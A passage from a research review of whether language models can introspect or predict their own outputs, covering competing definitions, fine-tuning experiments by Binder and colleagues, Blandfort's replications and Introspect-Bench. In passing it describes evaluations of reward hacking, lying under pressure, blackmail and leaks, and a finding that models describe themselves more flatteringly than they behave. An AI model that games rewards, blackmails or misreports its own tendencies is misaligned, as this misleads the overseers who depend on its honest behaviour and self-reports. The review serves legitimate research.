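These disputes are partly about what a model must do to count as introspecting. Binder and colleagues count a correct report as introspection only if a stronger model with the same training data would not give it. Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require that the model accurately describe an internal state or mechanism, and that a causal process lead from that state or mechanism to the description. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* requires that the model get more reliable information about its internal states than a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could get using the same amount of computation or less.

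Suppose a model would answer "Fuji" to a question, and through internal self-simulation it correctly predicts that the second letter of its answer would be "u". A stronger model with the same training data predicts "v", because it predicts that the first model would answer "Everest". Binder and colleagues would count the first model's prediction as introspection. They would not count it if the stronger model had also predicted "Fuji", even though nothing inside the first model would have changed.

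Under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, the outsider's answer doesn't matter. The prediction meets the definition if the model's tendency to continue with "Fuji" is an internal state, because that tendency caused the model's answer.

Read literally, the definition that limits a third party to equal computation doesn't count the model's prediction of "u" as privileged access, or any other prediction about a one-word response. A third party can send the unfinished sentence to the model, get "Fuji" back and read off the second letter. This takes a shorter prompt than the hypothetical question and about as many forward passes, and at temperature 0 it's never wrong. The definition could still count a prediction about a 300-token film review, because generating the review would take far more computation than asking for the prediction.

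This is probably not the intended meaning, since the paper cites Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged self-access. The definition needs a limit on what the third party may do with the model. Aoki and colleagues provide one by considering an outsider who knows only the model's input and output texts. If this outsider doesn't see the prediction itself, the "u" can show privileged access.

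Aoki and colleagues apply their definition to control instead of prediction. They told four models to repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score, without telling them that the score was computed from their activations. The text never changed, so a model could raise the score only by changing its internal state. Some settings showed significant effects, but these were small and inconsistent. With sentences from film reviews, the activations drifted in the same direction even when the score was random.

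### The temperature example

The definitions also give different results for a model that works out its own temperature. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and answered "high".

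They accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which then affected the answer. In another case, Gemini wrote a poem and said it had read the poem aloud several times while revising it. They reject that case because the description most likely imitates what human writers say, with no causal link to what the model did.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* objects with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then report correctly whether they have a fever, and the report is causally linked to the fever, but this isn't introspection because anyone else could have read the thermometer. Similarly, anyone could judge Gemini's sampling temperature from the sentence it wrote.

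The paper also tested how reliable such reports are. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. Their temperature reports followed the style of the text. All four nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting.

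In a second experiment, models judged the temperature behind sentences written by themselves and by the other models. They did no better than chance, even for sentences they had just written. This shows that their reports were unreliable, but it's weak evidence about privileged access in general. The temperature is not an input to the network, so a model can infer it only from text that others can read too. In self-prediction, by contrast, the model predicts an output that depends on its own parameters.

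### Representing a response as one's own

Singh and colleagues argue that even undisputed privileged access would not be enough for introspection, which also requires second-order computation, where the model represents its own states as its own states. Everything a language model does depends on its activations, including classifying a film review as positive, and nobody calls that classification introspection.

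Accurate reports about internal states don't show that a model represents those states. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Its reports might be very reliable, but the rule would no more represent the model's state than the metal strip in a thermostat represents the room's temperature.

Internal self-simulation can give a model privileged access without any second-order computation. The network computes "Fuji" using its own parameters, and an outsider with different parameters may compute "Everest" and get the letter wrong. But the step from "Fuji" to "u" could be the same as if a user had typed "Fuji" and asked how to spell it, so the network doesn't have to represent the word as its own response.

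A network can simulate its own response without representing that the question is about itself, because it continues the quoted text in its own way by default. It would need to represent the difference between itself and others only to do something else, such as predict another model's response.

Lindsey makes a similar distinction. To demonstrate introspective awareness, a model's description of its state must meet four criteria:

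- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes.
- This influence stays inside the network and does not pass through text that the model has already written.
- It derives from an internal representation of the state, and does not merely put the state into words.

Internal self-simulation can meet the first three criteria without the fourth. Lindsey also prefers to reserve "introspection" for access to internal states, and to call knowledge of facts about the model's behaviour, such as "If someone asked me X, I would answer Y", self-modelling or self-simulation.

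A model can even have knowledge about one of its own processes without using that process to get it. In earlier research that Lindsey cites, the mechanism a model used to judge whether it knew a person or thing appeared to be separate from the one that retrieved information about that person or thing.

Singh and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence for second-order computation. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and the model should use it for other purposes, such as deciding how cautiously to answer. Researchers should also be able to separate what the representation is about from the cue that usually triggers it.

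The last idea could be adapted to self-prediction. An experimenter could take a prompt that the model answers with "Everest", add several mentions of Mount Fuji that don't change the answer, and ask the model for the second letter of its answer. A model that spells whichever mountain is most active in its network might say "u", while one that tracks its own response would say "v". Even a "v" would not prove that the model represents "Everest" as its own response, since it could have worked out the word and spelled it. Singh and colleagues concede that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

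## Models trained to predict their own outputs

Without special training, 2024 models predicted their own outputs about as well as a fixed guess. In October of that year, Binder and colleagues reported that brief fine-tuning made models much better at predicting their own outputs, and that other models trained on the same answers were less accurate at predicting them. They worked with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The 2025 conference version has the same main numbers, plus an extra control experiment and more cautious claims.

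### The training

The experiments used twelve sets of prompts, six for training and six for testing. The table pairs each training set with the test set most like it.

| Training | Testing |
|---|---|
| Complete a sentence from Wikipedia | Complete a sentence from a story |
| Name the next country in a list | Name the next animal in a list |
| Name the next colour in a list | Give the next word in a list |
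| Dilemmas about making money | Dilemmas about short-term gain |
| Dilemmas about gaining power | Dilemmas about saving oneself |
| School science questions (ARC) | Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) |

Binder and colleagues chose up to 1,000 prompts from each training set, recorded the model's responses at temperature 0, and wrote hypothetical questions about several properties of each response. They then trained the model on the resulting 30,000 or so questions and answers, using each only once to limit memorisation.

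A model can't pass the test by repeating answers from its training, because the test uses types of prompts that were not in the training data. However, these types are similar to the ones it was trained on. For example, training a model to predict the second letter of the next country it would name prepares it well to predict the second letter of the next animal it would name.

On the test sets, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. These averages cover very different results for different properties:

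| Property | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% | 63.2% | 28.4% | 67.3% |
| Third word | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Second character | 19.0% | 49.8% | 19.1% | 47.6% |
| Even or odd number | 40.4% | 60.7% | 57.7% | 63.2% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| Ethical stance | 78.0% | 86.8% | 60.4% | 72.7% |
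| Among given options | 77.5% | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.3% |

Some of the improvement comes from the models no longer refusing to answer. GPT-4o's 40.4% on even and odd numbers is worse than random guessing, which is hard to explain unless many of its answers were refusals or in the wrong format. But GPT-3.5 got worse after training at predicting whether its number would be even, falling from 60.4% to 45.9%.

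Accuracy drops steeply after the first word. The trained GPT-4o predicted its first word correctly about 62% of the time, its second word 15% and its third word 9%. Accuracy for characters fell more slowly, from 58% for the first to 49% for the second and 39% for the third. This fits what a single forward pass normally computes, since the model has to work out the first word anyway to respond, while the second word depends on a token it has not yet written. The first few characters mostly belong to the same word, so once the model has worked out that word, it only needs to spell it. But later words also vary more from prompt to prompt, which makes them harder for any predictor.

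### Can another model learn to do it?

Binder and colleagues tested whether the trained models were using information that other models lack by training other models on the same task. Training a model to predict itself changes its behaviour a little, so they trained the other models on responses from the already fine-tuned model, whose behaviour both it and the other models would have to predict in the test. The other models received the same number and mix of examples as the self-predicting model.

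Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage. GPT-3.5 was an exception, predicting itself only 0.8 percentage points more accurately than other models did on the test sets and showing no advantage on new prompts of the types used in training.

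More data did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped rising at 35.2%, after about 10,000 examples, and its accuracy in predicting GPT-4 levelled off at around 36%.

Binder and colleagues also considered two ways training could have produced the advantage without giving the model access to itself. The model might have adopted a simple rule, such as repeating the last item in a list, but another capable model would have learned that rule too. Training might also have made the model's behaviour more uniform and therefore easier to predict. To test this, they selected prompts so that responses varied about as much after training as before, and the results held.

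The outsiders had learned to answer questions about what "you" would say, although the correct answers described a different model. To control for this wording, Binder and colleagues replaced "you" with "another model" in the conference version and had GPT-4o predict GPT-4 again. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy.

The appendix compares every model's predictions with every model's behaviour. All nine outsiders, the models trained to predict a different model, predicted themselves better than the model they had trained on, by 8 to 15 percentage points. This makes them look less like outsiders. For example, the GPT-4o trained to predict Llama matched Llama's responses 32% of the time and its own 42% of the time. The Llama trained to predict GPT-4o matched GPT-4o's responses 37% of the time and its own 45% of the time.

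Models trained on another model's answers learned something about that model. GPT-4o trained on Llama's answers matched Llama 32% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-4o trained only on its own answers. But much of what they learned seems to have been how to answer this type of question, and they then answered largely according to their own policies.

This is good evidence that models draw on their own behaviour when they answer hypothetical questions, since they did so even when the training rewarded something else. It is weaker evidence that a well-informed observer could not have predicted the model, because the experiment's expert on that model was often, in effect, describing itself. An observer that could suppress its own answer might do better than 35%.

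### Calibration

Binder and colleagues then sampled responses and predictions at temperature 1 to see whether the trained models were also calibrated. They asked Llama for the second character of the next animal in a list. The predicted frequencies were off by an average of 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 points after self-prediction training. A Llama trained to predict GPT-4o instead was off by 21.3 points.

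The result is surprising because the training data contained no probabilities. All the recorded responses were generated at temperature 0, so if a model would say "cat" 60% of the time and "bear" 30%, its training example gave only "a" as the second character. A model that fit this data perfectly would answer "a" every time and be badly calibrated. Llama's predictions instead came to reflect its less likely responses as well, including the second and third most likely.

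Binder and colleagues found similar improvements across several properties for GPT-4o, but a weaker effect for Llama on properties other than the second character. The curves for both models still departed from perfect calibration in places.

The model can do this without representing a distribution, because its uncertainty about the animal can carry over into its prediction of the letter. But the information about the less likely animals must have come from somewhere other than the fine-tuning data.

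### Changing the behaviour

If a model had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions would go out of date when its behaviour changed. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 ordinary responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions. This changed how GPT-4o responded, including to prompts outside the training data.

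They then asked hypothetical questions about prompts whose responses had changed. The predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

| Property | Match with old behaviour | Match with new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 22.5% | 43.6% |
| Second character | 23.7% | 33.8% |
| Third character | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Ethical stance | 24.0% | 76.0% |
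| Among given options | 33.6% | 66.4% |

The last two properties have only two possible values, so when the value has changed, a prediction that doesn't match the new behaviour must match the old. This is why each of their rows adds up to 100%. Random guessing would score 50%, so 76% is clearly above chance and 66.4% more modestly so. The effect was similar in GPT-4 and weaker in GPT-3.5.

The experiment rules out that the model was mainly repeating what it had learned about itself in the first round of training. It doesn't show that only the model itself could have made the new predictions. Binder and colleagues argue that another model given the same data would be unlikely to change in the same way, but they did not train a different model on the Claude responses to check.

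The model also doesn't need to have noticed that it changed in order to predict its new behaviour. A hypothetical question quotes the original prompt, so the same altered parameters process that prompt whether the model is responding or predicting. Any change that turns "Fuji" into "Everest" in the response is likely to do the same in an intermediate step of the prediction. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, 2025) reports that models could do something closer to noticing, which was to recognise that fine-tuning had given them a backdoor-like behaviour, meaning one that appears only under certain conditions.

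### What training did not improve

Models were poor at predicting properties of their long responses. Binder and colleagues asked them to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the number of words in a response, and whether a film review would be positive. They also asked whether the model would get a factual question right, whether an opinion in the prompt would bias its answer, and whether it would change its answer if the user replied "Are you sure?" Most models did no better than always giving the most common answer. The researchers left these properties out of the main comparison because a model that cannot predict a property cannot show an advantage over an outsider. The headline averages therefore cover only properties that models could predict to some extent.

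The trained models did not improve at self-knowledge in general. Binder and colleagues evaluated them on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Scores improved on a task much like the ones in training, but not consistently on the others.

### Objections and replies

In public discussion of the paper, one reader called the main result obvious, since a model should resemble itself more than it resembles another model. The reader compared it to fitting a linear and a logistic regression to each half of a data set. The two linear regressions would agree with each other more than with either logistic regression, but nobody would call them introspective. The authors replied that models don't always have an advantage in predicting themselves, since most lack it before being trained on the task and GPT-3.5 barely had it afterward.

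A more specific version of the objection is that fine-tuning teaches a model to ignore a question's hypothetical framing. The model would then treat "What would be the third letter of your response to 'Name the next country'?" as "What is the third letter of the next country?" It would answer in two steps, finding the country and then its third letter, just as it would identify the 42nd US president and then his mother. On this view, the model answers without using any knowledge of its own behaviour.

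The authors largely accepted this description of the process but not the conclusion. They argued that there is no correct next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, so the answer depends on which model is responding, and a model that correctly predicts its own answer has reported a fact about itself. They called the mechanism simple and said they had never claimed anything more sophisticated.

The results for the nine outsiders favour the sceptics' account of what the training does. A model that had learned to ignore the opening phrase would still answer as itself, whichever model the questions are about. If the sceptics are right, whether to call this introspection depends on how the word is defined, which the experiments cannot settle.

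Another reader thought the accuracy suspiciously low, arguing that a model with access to its own response should learn to use it during training and score close to 100%. The authors replied that models were much more accurate when asked to repeat the whole response, and that GPT-3.5 could do this well even though it struggled to extract a property of the response. Much of the difficulty is therefore in extracting the property. They added that OpenAI's models don't always give the same response at temperature 0, so even a perfect predictor would score below 100%.

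Others asked why a model with access to itself should need training to predict its own outputs. In the paper's interpretation, the training brings out an ability the model already had. The evidence it gives is that more data stopped helping beyond a certain amount, both for self-prediction and for other models trained to predict the same model's outputs. This is consistent with the paper's view, but a newly learned skill can also plateau.

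The 2024 paper defined introspection as acquiring knowledge that is not contained in or derived from training data. One reader objected that training data determines everything about a model. The reply was that chance also plays a part, for example in the random numbers from which training starts. In a footnote to the conference version, Binder and colleagues concede that an outsider's failure to predict a fact does not prove that nobody could derive it from the data.

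### A later replication

Blandfort repeated the training on four newer models, using 30,000 questions about single responses. It worked on all of them:

| Model | Before | After | Most-common-answer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% | 73.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% | 70.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% | 64.7% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% | 71.4% | 38.4% |

The scores are higher than the 2024 scores, though the mix of questions may explain some of the difference. The study reports no other models trained on the same answers, so it confirms that models can learn to predict their own outputs but doesn't show how much of their success depends on access to themselves.

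### A record that goes out of date

Most of Blandfort's fine-tuning experiments concern rates of behaviour across many prompts. They show a problem with any training of this kind, which is that teaching a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 83 out of 100 questions of a certain type, and a researcher trains it to predict that number. If the trained model answers "yes" to only 70, its prediction of 83 is wrong, even though it correctly described the model before training.

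The researcher could start again from the original model and train it to say 70. That would change its behaviour too, perhaps to 66, and a third attempt might give 65. With these invented numbers the process settles at about 64, where the trained model does what it has learned to say. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. In Blandfort's notation, one round of training is

G(M) = finetune(M₀, behaviour(M))

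M₀ is the original model, and G(M) is the model produced by training M₀ on a record of M's behaviour. The goal is a model M* for which M* = G(M*), so that training M₀ on a record of M*'s behaviour produces M* again. Repeated rounds of training may not reach M*, since each round could overshoot the last.

Blandfort ran one round and measured how far the result was from a fixed point. The behaviour came from 151 categories of yes-or-no questions, each about a tendency such as wanting power. In some questions "yes" expresses the tendency ("Would you like more influence?"), and in others "no" does ("Would you turn down more influence?"). The measure is how often a model expresses the tendency in the first kind of question minus how often it does in the second, so a model with rates of 40% and 15% has a gap of 0.25. This gap is useful for testing self-knowledge because it hardly correlates between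 models, so knowing how AI assistants generally behave doesn't help to predict it.

The table shows results on 40 categories that were not used in training. The first three columns of figures are correlations between predicted and actual gaps. The last column shows how much training changed the actual gaps.

| Model | Before training | After, against new behaviour | After, against old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
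|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.463 | 0.934 | 0.736 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.762 | 0.851 | 0.949 | 0.117 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.761 | 0.949 | 0.942 | 0.051 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.173 | 0.719 | 0.713 | 0.042 |

All four models predicted themselves better after training. Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, so its predictions fit the old and new versions equally well, and one round of training almost reached a fixed point. DeepSeek's behaviour changed even less, and its predictions improved the most but were still the least accurate of the four. Qwen was the clearest case of predictions fitting the old model (0.949) better than the new one (0.851). A researcher who checked its predictions only against the training record would overestimate how well it predicts itself.

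Llama's behaviour changed the most. Blandfort writes that Llama's self-description still partly fits its old behaviour, but the figures in the table show a better fit to the new behaviour. Llama is therefore a poor example of an outdated self-description, although the large change in its behaviour is not in doubt.

Binder and colleagues had avoided this problem by checking predictions against the fine-tuned model. Their comparison of all the models also provides a rough test of whether the predictions follow the fine-tuned model or the original. The self-trained GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 50% of the time and the original GPT-4o's behaviour 40% of the time, even though all its training answers came from the original. Llama's predictions matched each version 49% of the time. Predictions of single responses can therefore reflect a change that the training itself causes, as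 they also did in the experiment with Claude's responses.

Training can also improve self-prediction by making a model's behaviour more typical. Blandfort checked for this on DiscrimEval, which tests whether a model's decisions about people depend on their demographic group. As a control, Blandfort predicted each model's behaviour from the average behaviour of other models. This control becomes more accurate only if the model becomes more typical. After training on rates, the correlation between Gemma's self-description and its behaviour rose by 0.408. The control's correlation rose by 0.119, leaving a gain of 0.289 that may reflect knowledge of Gemma in particular. Subtracting the control's gain reduced Llama's gain from 0.218 to 0.092. When Llama was trained on single responses instead, none of its gain on this test remained after the subtraction.

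### Gains that stay at one level

Training on single responses and training on rates improved different things. After training on single responses, Blandfort's models were far better at predicting individual responses, but the correlation between their general self-descriptions and their behaviour barely changed. Showing them the exact test questions and asking how often they would behave in a certain way made little difference. The correlation went from 0.45 to 0.50 for Llama and from 0.23 to 0.24 for Qwen.

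Training on rates improved the models' statements about rates, mostly for behaviour related to the training questions. It did not reliably help when the models could see the test questions. In that condition, on PropensityBench, which measures harmful tendencies, Gemma's correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.72 after training on rates, while Llama's fell from 0.51 to −0.13. Such large, opposite changes suggest that the effect of training on any one benchmark is hard to predict, and that the individual results behind the averages are quite noisy.

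Blandfort hypothesises that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about how it would respond, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. This would explain the fast, large gains on single responses. But no single forward pass contains a rate across hundreds of situations, which only describes how the model would behave if someone ran it hundreds of times. Training can then only attach a number to a type of question, as if the model were learning a fact about somebody else, and such facts would not carry over to new types of behaviour.

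Researchers can test the hypothesis without looking inside the network. If the difficulty is in adding up many responses, a model should do worse when it sees all the questions together and estimates one rate than when it predicts each response separately and the researcher takes the average. If the model can work out its responses but doesn't do so unprompted, it should improve when told to write each response before judging it. Blandfort also proposes a more direct test for open-weight models, training a simple classifier to read a model's rates of behaviour from its activations. If the classifier succeeded where the model's own answers failed, the network would contain the information but the model would be unable to report it.

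## Models asked to predict themselves without special training

If a model's activations already contain information about its next response, as Blandfort suggests, models should be able to predict themselves to some extent without being trained to. In 2024 they barely could, partly because they refused about half of the questions. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models and seem to contradict each other. Naphade and colleagues found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can predict it, and conclude that models have privileged access to their own policies. Blandfort concludes that a model's predictions about itself mostly describe AI assistants in general.

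### The tasks in Introspect-Bench

Naphade and colleagues call their test Introspect-Bench. It turns their operators into these tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| K-th word | Predict a given word of its response to a prompt | Exact match |
| Ethical dilemma | Predict the probabilities it will give two options after reasoning in writing | KL divergence |
| Paraphrase recognition | Read its own text and pick which of three prompts led to it | Share correct |
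| Heads Up | Write ten clues for a word, then guess the word from the clues | Share correct |
| Prompt reconstruction | Read its own text and write a prompt that would lead to it | Similarity of the old and new texts |

Apart from the dilemmas, the tasks use creative-writing prompts from Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 instructions. The models mostly respond at temperature 0.

Only the K-th word and dilemma tasks test whether a model can predict its own output. In paraphrase recognition and prompt reconstruction, the text already exists and the model has to infer the prompt. Any careful reader could infer much of the prompt from, for example, a story about a lighthouse keeper who fears the sea. In paraphrase recognition, random guessing would be right a third of the time.

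Heads Up is named after a party game. The prompt for the clues doesn't say who will guess, so the model has no cue to tailor them to itself. Good clues for "elephant" would work for almost any model, so a high score may show only that the model writes good clues.

### Predicting the K-th word

In this task, the prompt quotes a question and asks for the K-th word that the model "will output when answering this question normally". Scores ranged from 38% to 60%, and Llama 3.3 70B scored highest. These scores are high compared with Binder and colleagues' 2024 results, in which GPT-4o without special training predicted its first word 41.5% of the time and its third word 7.4% of the time.

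Newer models may be better at this, or refuse less often. But creative writing also has stock openings, such as "Once upon a time", so a model that knows how assistants tend to begin stories could get several words right without any access to itself. Naphade and colleagues don't report what a model would score by always giving the most common word at each position, so we can't tell how much of the 38% to 60% reflects knowledge of the particular response.

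The prompt may also help the models by accident, because it illustrates the required format with the answer "The", a common first word. A model that copied the example would be right whenever its response began with "The".

It is also unclear how far ahead the models had to predict. The main text describes values of K up to 10, but the appendix lists only 1, 2 and 3. This matters because Binder and colleagues found that later words are much harder to predict.

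### Predicting a verdict on a dilemma

To get varied dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues combined six moral conflicts (such as loyalty against truth), five relationships, five settings and five complications. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a dilemma with two options for each of the 750 combinations.

They wanted to keep only controversial dilemmas. Three models acted as judges, each stating five times how likely it was to choose option A or B, and the researchers averaged each judge's answers. They then measured how much the three averages P, Q and R disagreed, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

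JSD = ⅓ [ KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M) + KL(R‖M) ]

M is the average of P, Q and R. Only dilemmas with a divergence above 0.2 were kept, which left 196. For example, if the judges give option A 90%, 50% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.25 nats, so the dilemma is kept. If they give it 80%, 50% and 20%, the divergence is only about 0.13 nats, so the dilemma is dropped.

The filter selects for disagreement between models, so each model may still be quite sure of its own answer. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are also among the models tested, and choosing dilemmas on which they disagree makes it harder for them to predict each other. That is reasonable if the aim is to find behaviour peculiar to one model, but any advantage models have in predicting themselves may be larger on these dilemmas than on ordinary ones.

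The model responds to each dilemma in three ways. It gives probabilities immediately, it predicts the probabilities it would give after reasoning step by step, and it gives probabilities after reasoning. The test measures whether the self-prediction is closer than the immediate answer to the probabilities given after reasoning. Suppose a model gives option A 60% immediately, predicts 75%, and gives 85% after reasoning (invented figures). The KL divergence from the final answer is 0.15 nats for the immediate answer and 0.03 for the self-prediction, so the model predicted part of the change.

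Naphade and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's self-predictions were closer to the target than its immediate answers were. This is their most interesting result, because a model can't get it by just giving its immediate answer. The target is a stated probability, though, not how often GPT-5.2 would choose each option.

A model could also produce this pattern with a general rule. If reasoning usually makes its answers more decisive, it could predict its final answers better by moving every immediate answer further from 50%, whatever the dilemma. Researchers could test for this by measuring the typical shift on half of the dilemmas and applying it to the immediate answers on the other half. If GPT-5.2's self-predictions were still closer to its final answers than these adjusted answers were, they would reflect something specific about each dilemma.

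### How strong is the self-advantage?

Naphade and colleagues report that the models predicted themselves better than they predicted one another (p = 0.021). If there were no real advantage, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

Even if the advantage is real, it isn't yet evidence of privileged access. Binder and colleagues trained the outside models on thousands of the target model's responses. The peer models in Introspect-Bench had no such training, so they had to rely on general knowledge or on what they would have written themselves. A model that answers every question as itself will then have an advantage in predicting itself whenever the models' responses differ. The responses were in fact quite similar, which leaves less room for an advantage but also lets a model score fairly well without knowing anything specific to itself.

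The way the study compares models adds another difficulty. Some models are better predictors than others, and some are easier to predict. To remove both effects, the researchers take the logarithm of each score and compute

C_ij = L_ij − (mean of row i) − (mean of column j) + (mean of all entries)

L_ij is the logarithm of the score that model j earns when predicting model i. A positive value where i and j are the same model counts as a self-advantage. But a model can get a positive value even when an outsider predicts it better than it predicts itself. In this invented example, both models get 0.075 for predicting themselves:

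| | Predicting A | Predicting B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 40% | 45% |

Model A predicts B's outputs correctly 50% of the time, while B predicts its own correctly only 45% of the time. B's adjusted score is positive because B predicts itself better than its weak general ability would suggest. But the usual argument for privileged access requires a model to predict itself better than a capable outside model does.

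The study's summary chart also averages four tasks, two of which (paraphrase recognition and Heads Up) don't test self-prediction, so the separate charts for the K-th word and the dilemmas are more relevant to self-prediction than the average. The summary chart leaves out prompt reconstruction, the task whose instructions invite the model to think first.

### Asking how often instead of what

Blandfort asked models how often they would do something across many situations. The study covers nine evaluations and tests six small or medium-sized models, along with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tests each of those last three with reasoning turned off and with low-effort reasoning, and counts the two settings as separate entries, for twelve entries in total.

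Each evaluation divides its situations into groups, called conditions, and measures a rate for each. In the test of reward hacking, for example, each condition is a school or university subject. The model takes a multiple-choice exam that shows how many points each option earns, and the highest-scoring option is one the model believes is wrong. The rate is how often the model picks that option.

In the weakest version of the question, researchers give the model only a description of the situation and ask in how many of 100 such cases it would act in a certain way. In a more informative version, they show the model the exact test items one at a time, ask it to predict its behaviour on each, and average the predictions. As a control, they ask the same question about the same items, but replace "you" with "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlation of each kind of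 prediction with the model's measured behaviour. The last column uses the average behaviour of the other models as the prediction for each model.

| Evaluation | "You", description | "You", exact items | AI agents in general, exact items | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias (DiscrimEval) | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Forbidden tools under pressure (PropensityBench) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
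| Correct exam answers | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Giving in to pushback | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Reward hacking | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Breaking airline policy (τ²) | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Passing customers to a human (τ²) | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaks and lethal inaction | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
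| Overall | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

Seeing the exact items helped a lot, but asking about "you" did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance (95% interval for the difference: −0.10 to +0.03).

The behaviour of other models was the best predictor overall, but this alone says little about self-knowledge. When models find the same subjects hard, one model's exam results will predict another's, however well each knows itself. Blandfort therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each behaviour is specific to the model:

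specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The share was only about 0.04 for exam answers, so a model had almost nothing specific to itself to predict. For breaking airline policy, it was about 0.97.

The share was also high for the other airline evaluation and for demographic bias, so self-knowledge could help most on these three. On demographic bias, asking the model about "you" predicted its behaviour no better than asking about AI agents in general. On the two airline evaluations, asking about "you" was better by about 0.20, but the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted the target's behaviour just as well (0.24 and 0.21). Each airline correlation is also based on only seven conditions, and the model saw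 only the start of a long conversation.

### Whose behaviour do the answers describe?

Across all nine evaluations, the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). This comparison slightly favours the average, because averaging cancels out some errors. Blandfort also compared each model's answers about itself with the behaviour of every model individually. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

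The advantage fell from 0.21 on the data used to develop the study to −0.11 on the final test data for PropensityBench, and from 0.17 to 0.03 for exam answers. Blandfort had written down thirteen expected results in advance. Nine held fully and one partly, but the expected advantage was among those that failed. Without a separate test set, the early figures could have been mistaken for evidence of self-knowledge in a few specific areas.

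Models may have some knowledge of themselves that these averages don't capture. After controlling for other models' behaviour, predictions from exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). This correlation came mainly from two behaviours, demographic bias and giving in to pushback. It might reflect self-knowledge, or just that reading the items carefully provides information missing from the other models' average.

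Models also showed no advantage in predicting themselves when they saw their own measured rates on other conditions. Their predictions scored 0.19, while a fixed outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.28 with the same record. In a larger comparison on the development data, six models predicted about equally well from their own records (0.24) and one another's (0.25), so the records were useful, but no more so to the models they described.

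Other research on general tendencies has found similar results. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and gave each to 25 models 30 times. The models' self-descriptions were very stable, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' responses was only 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while human raters found it slightly more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though even that figure is uncertain with only 25 models.

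*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested 25 models on four personality traits. Although the test scenarios were derived from the same statements that the models had rated, self-reports often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait. Kocielnik and colleagues found that self-reports did predict how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, even when the questionnaire and task were in separate conversations. Self-reports stopped predicting sycophancy when the two were separated.

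### A bias towards flattering answers

Models predicted different rates when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves when given a description, and 9 points lower when given the exact items. For exam answers, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves with a description and 2 points higher with the exact items.

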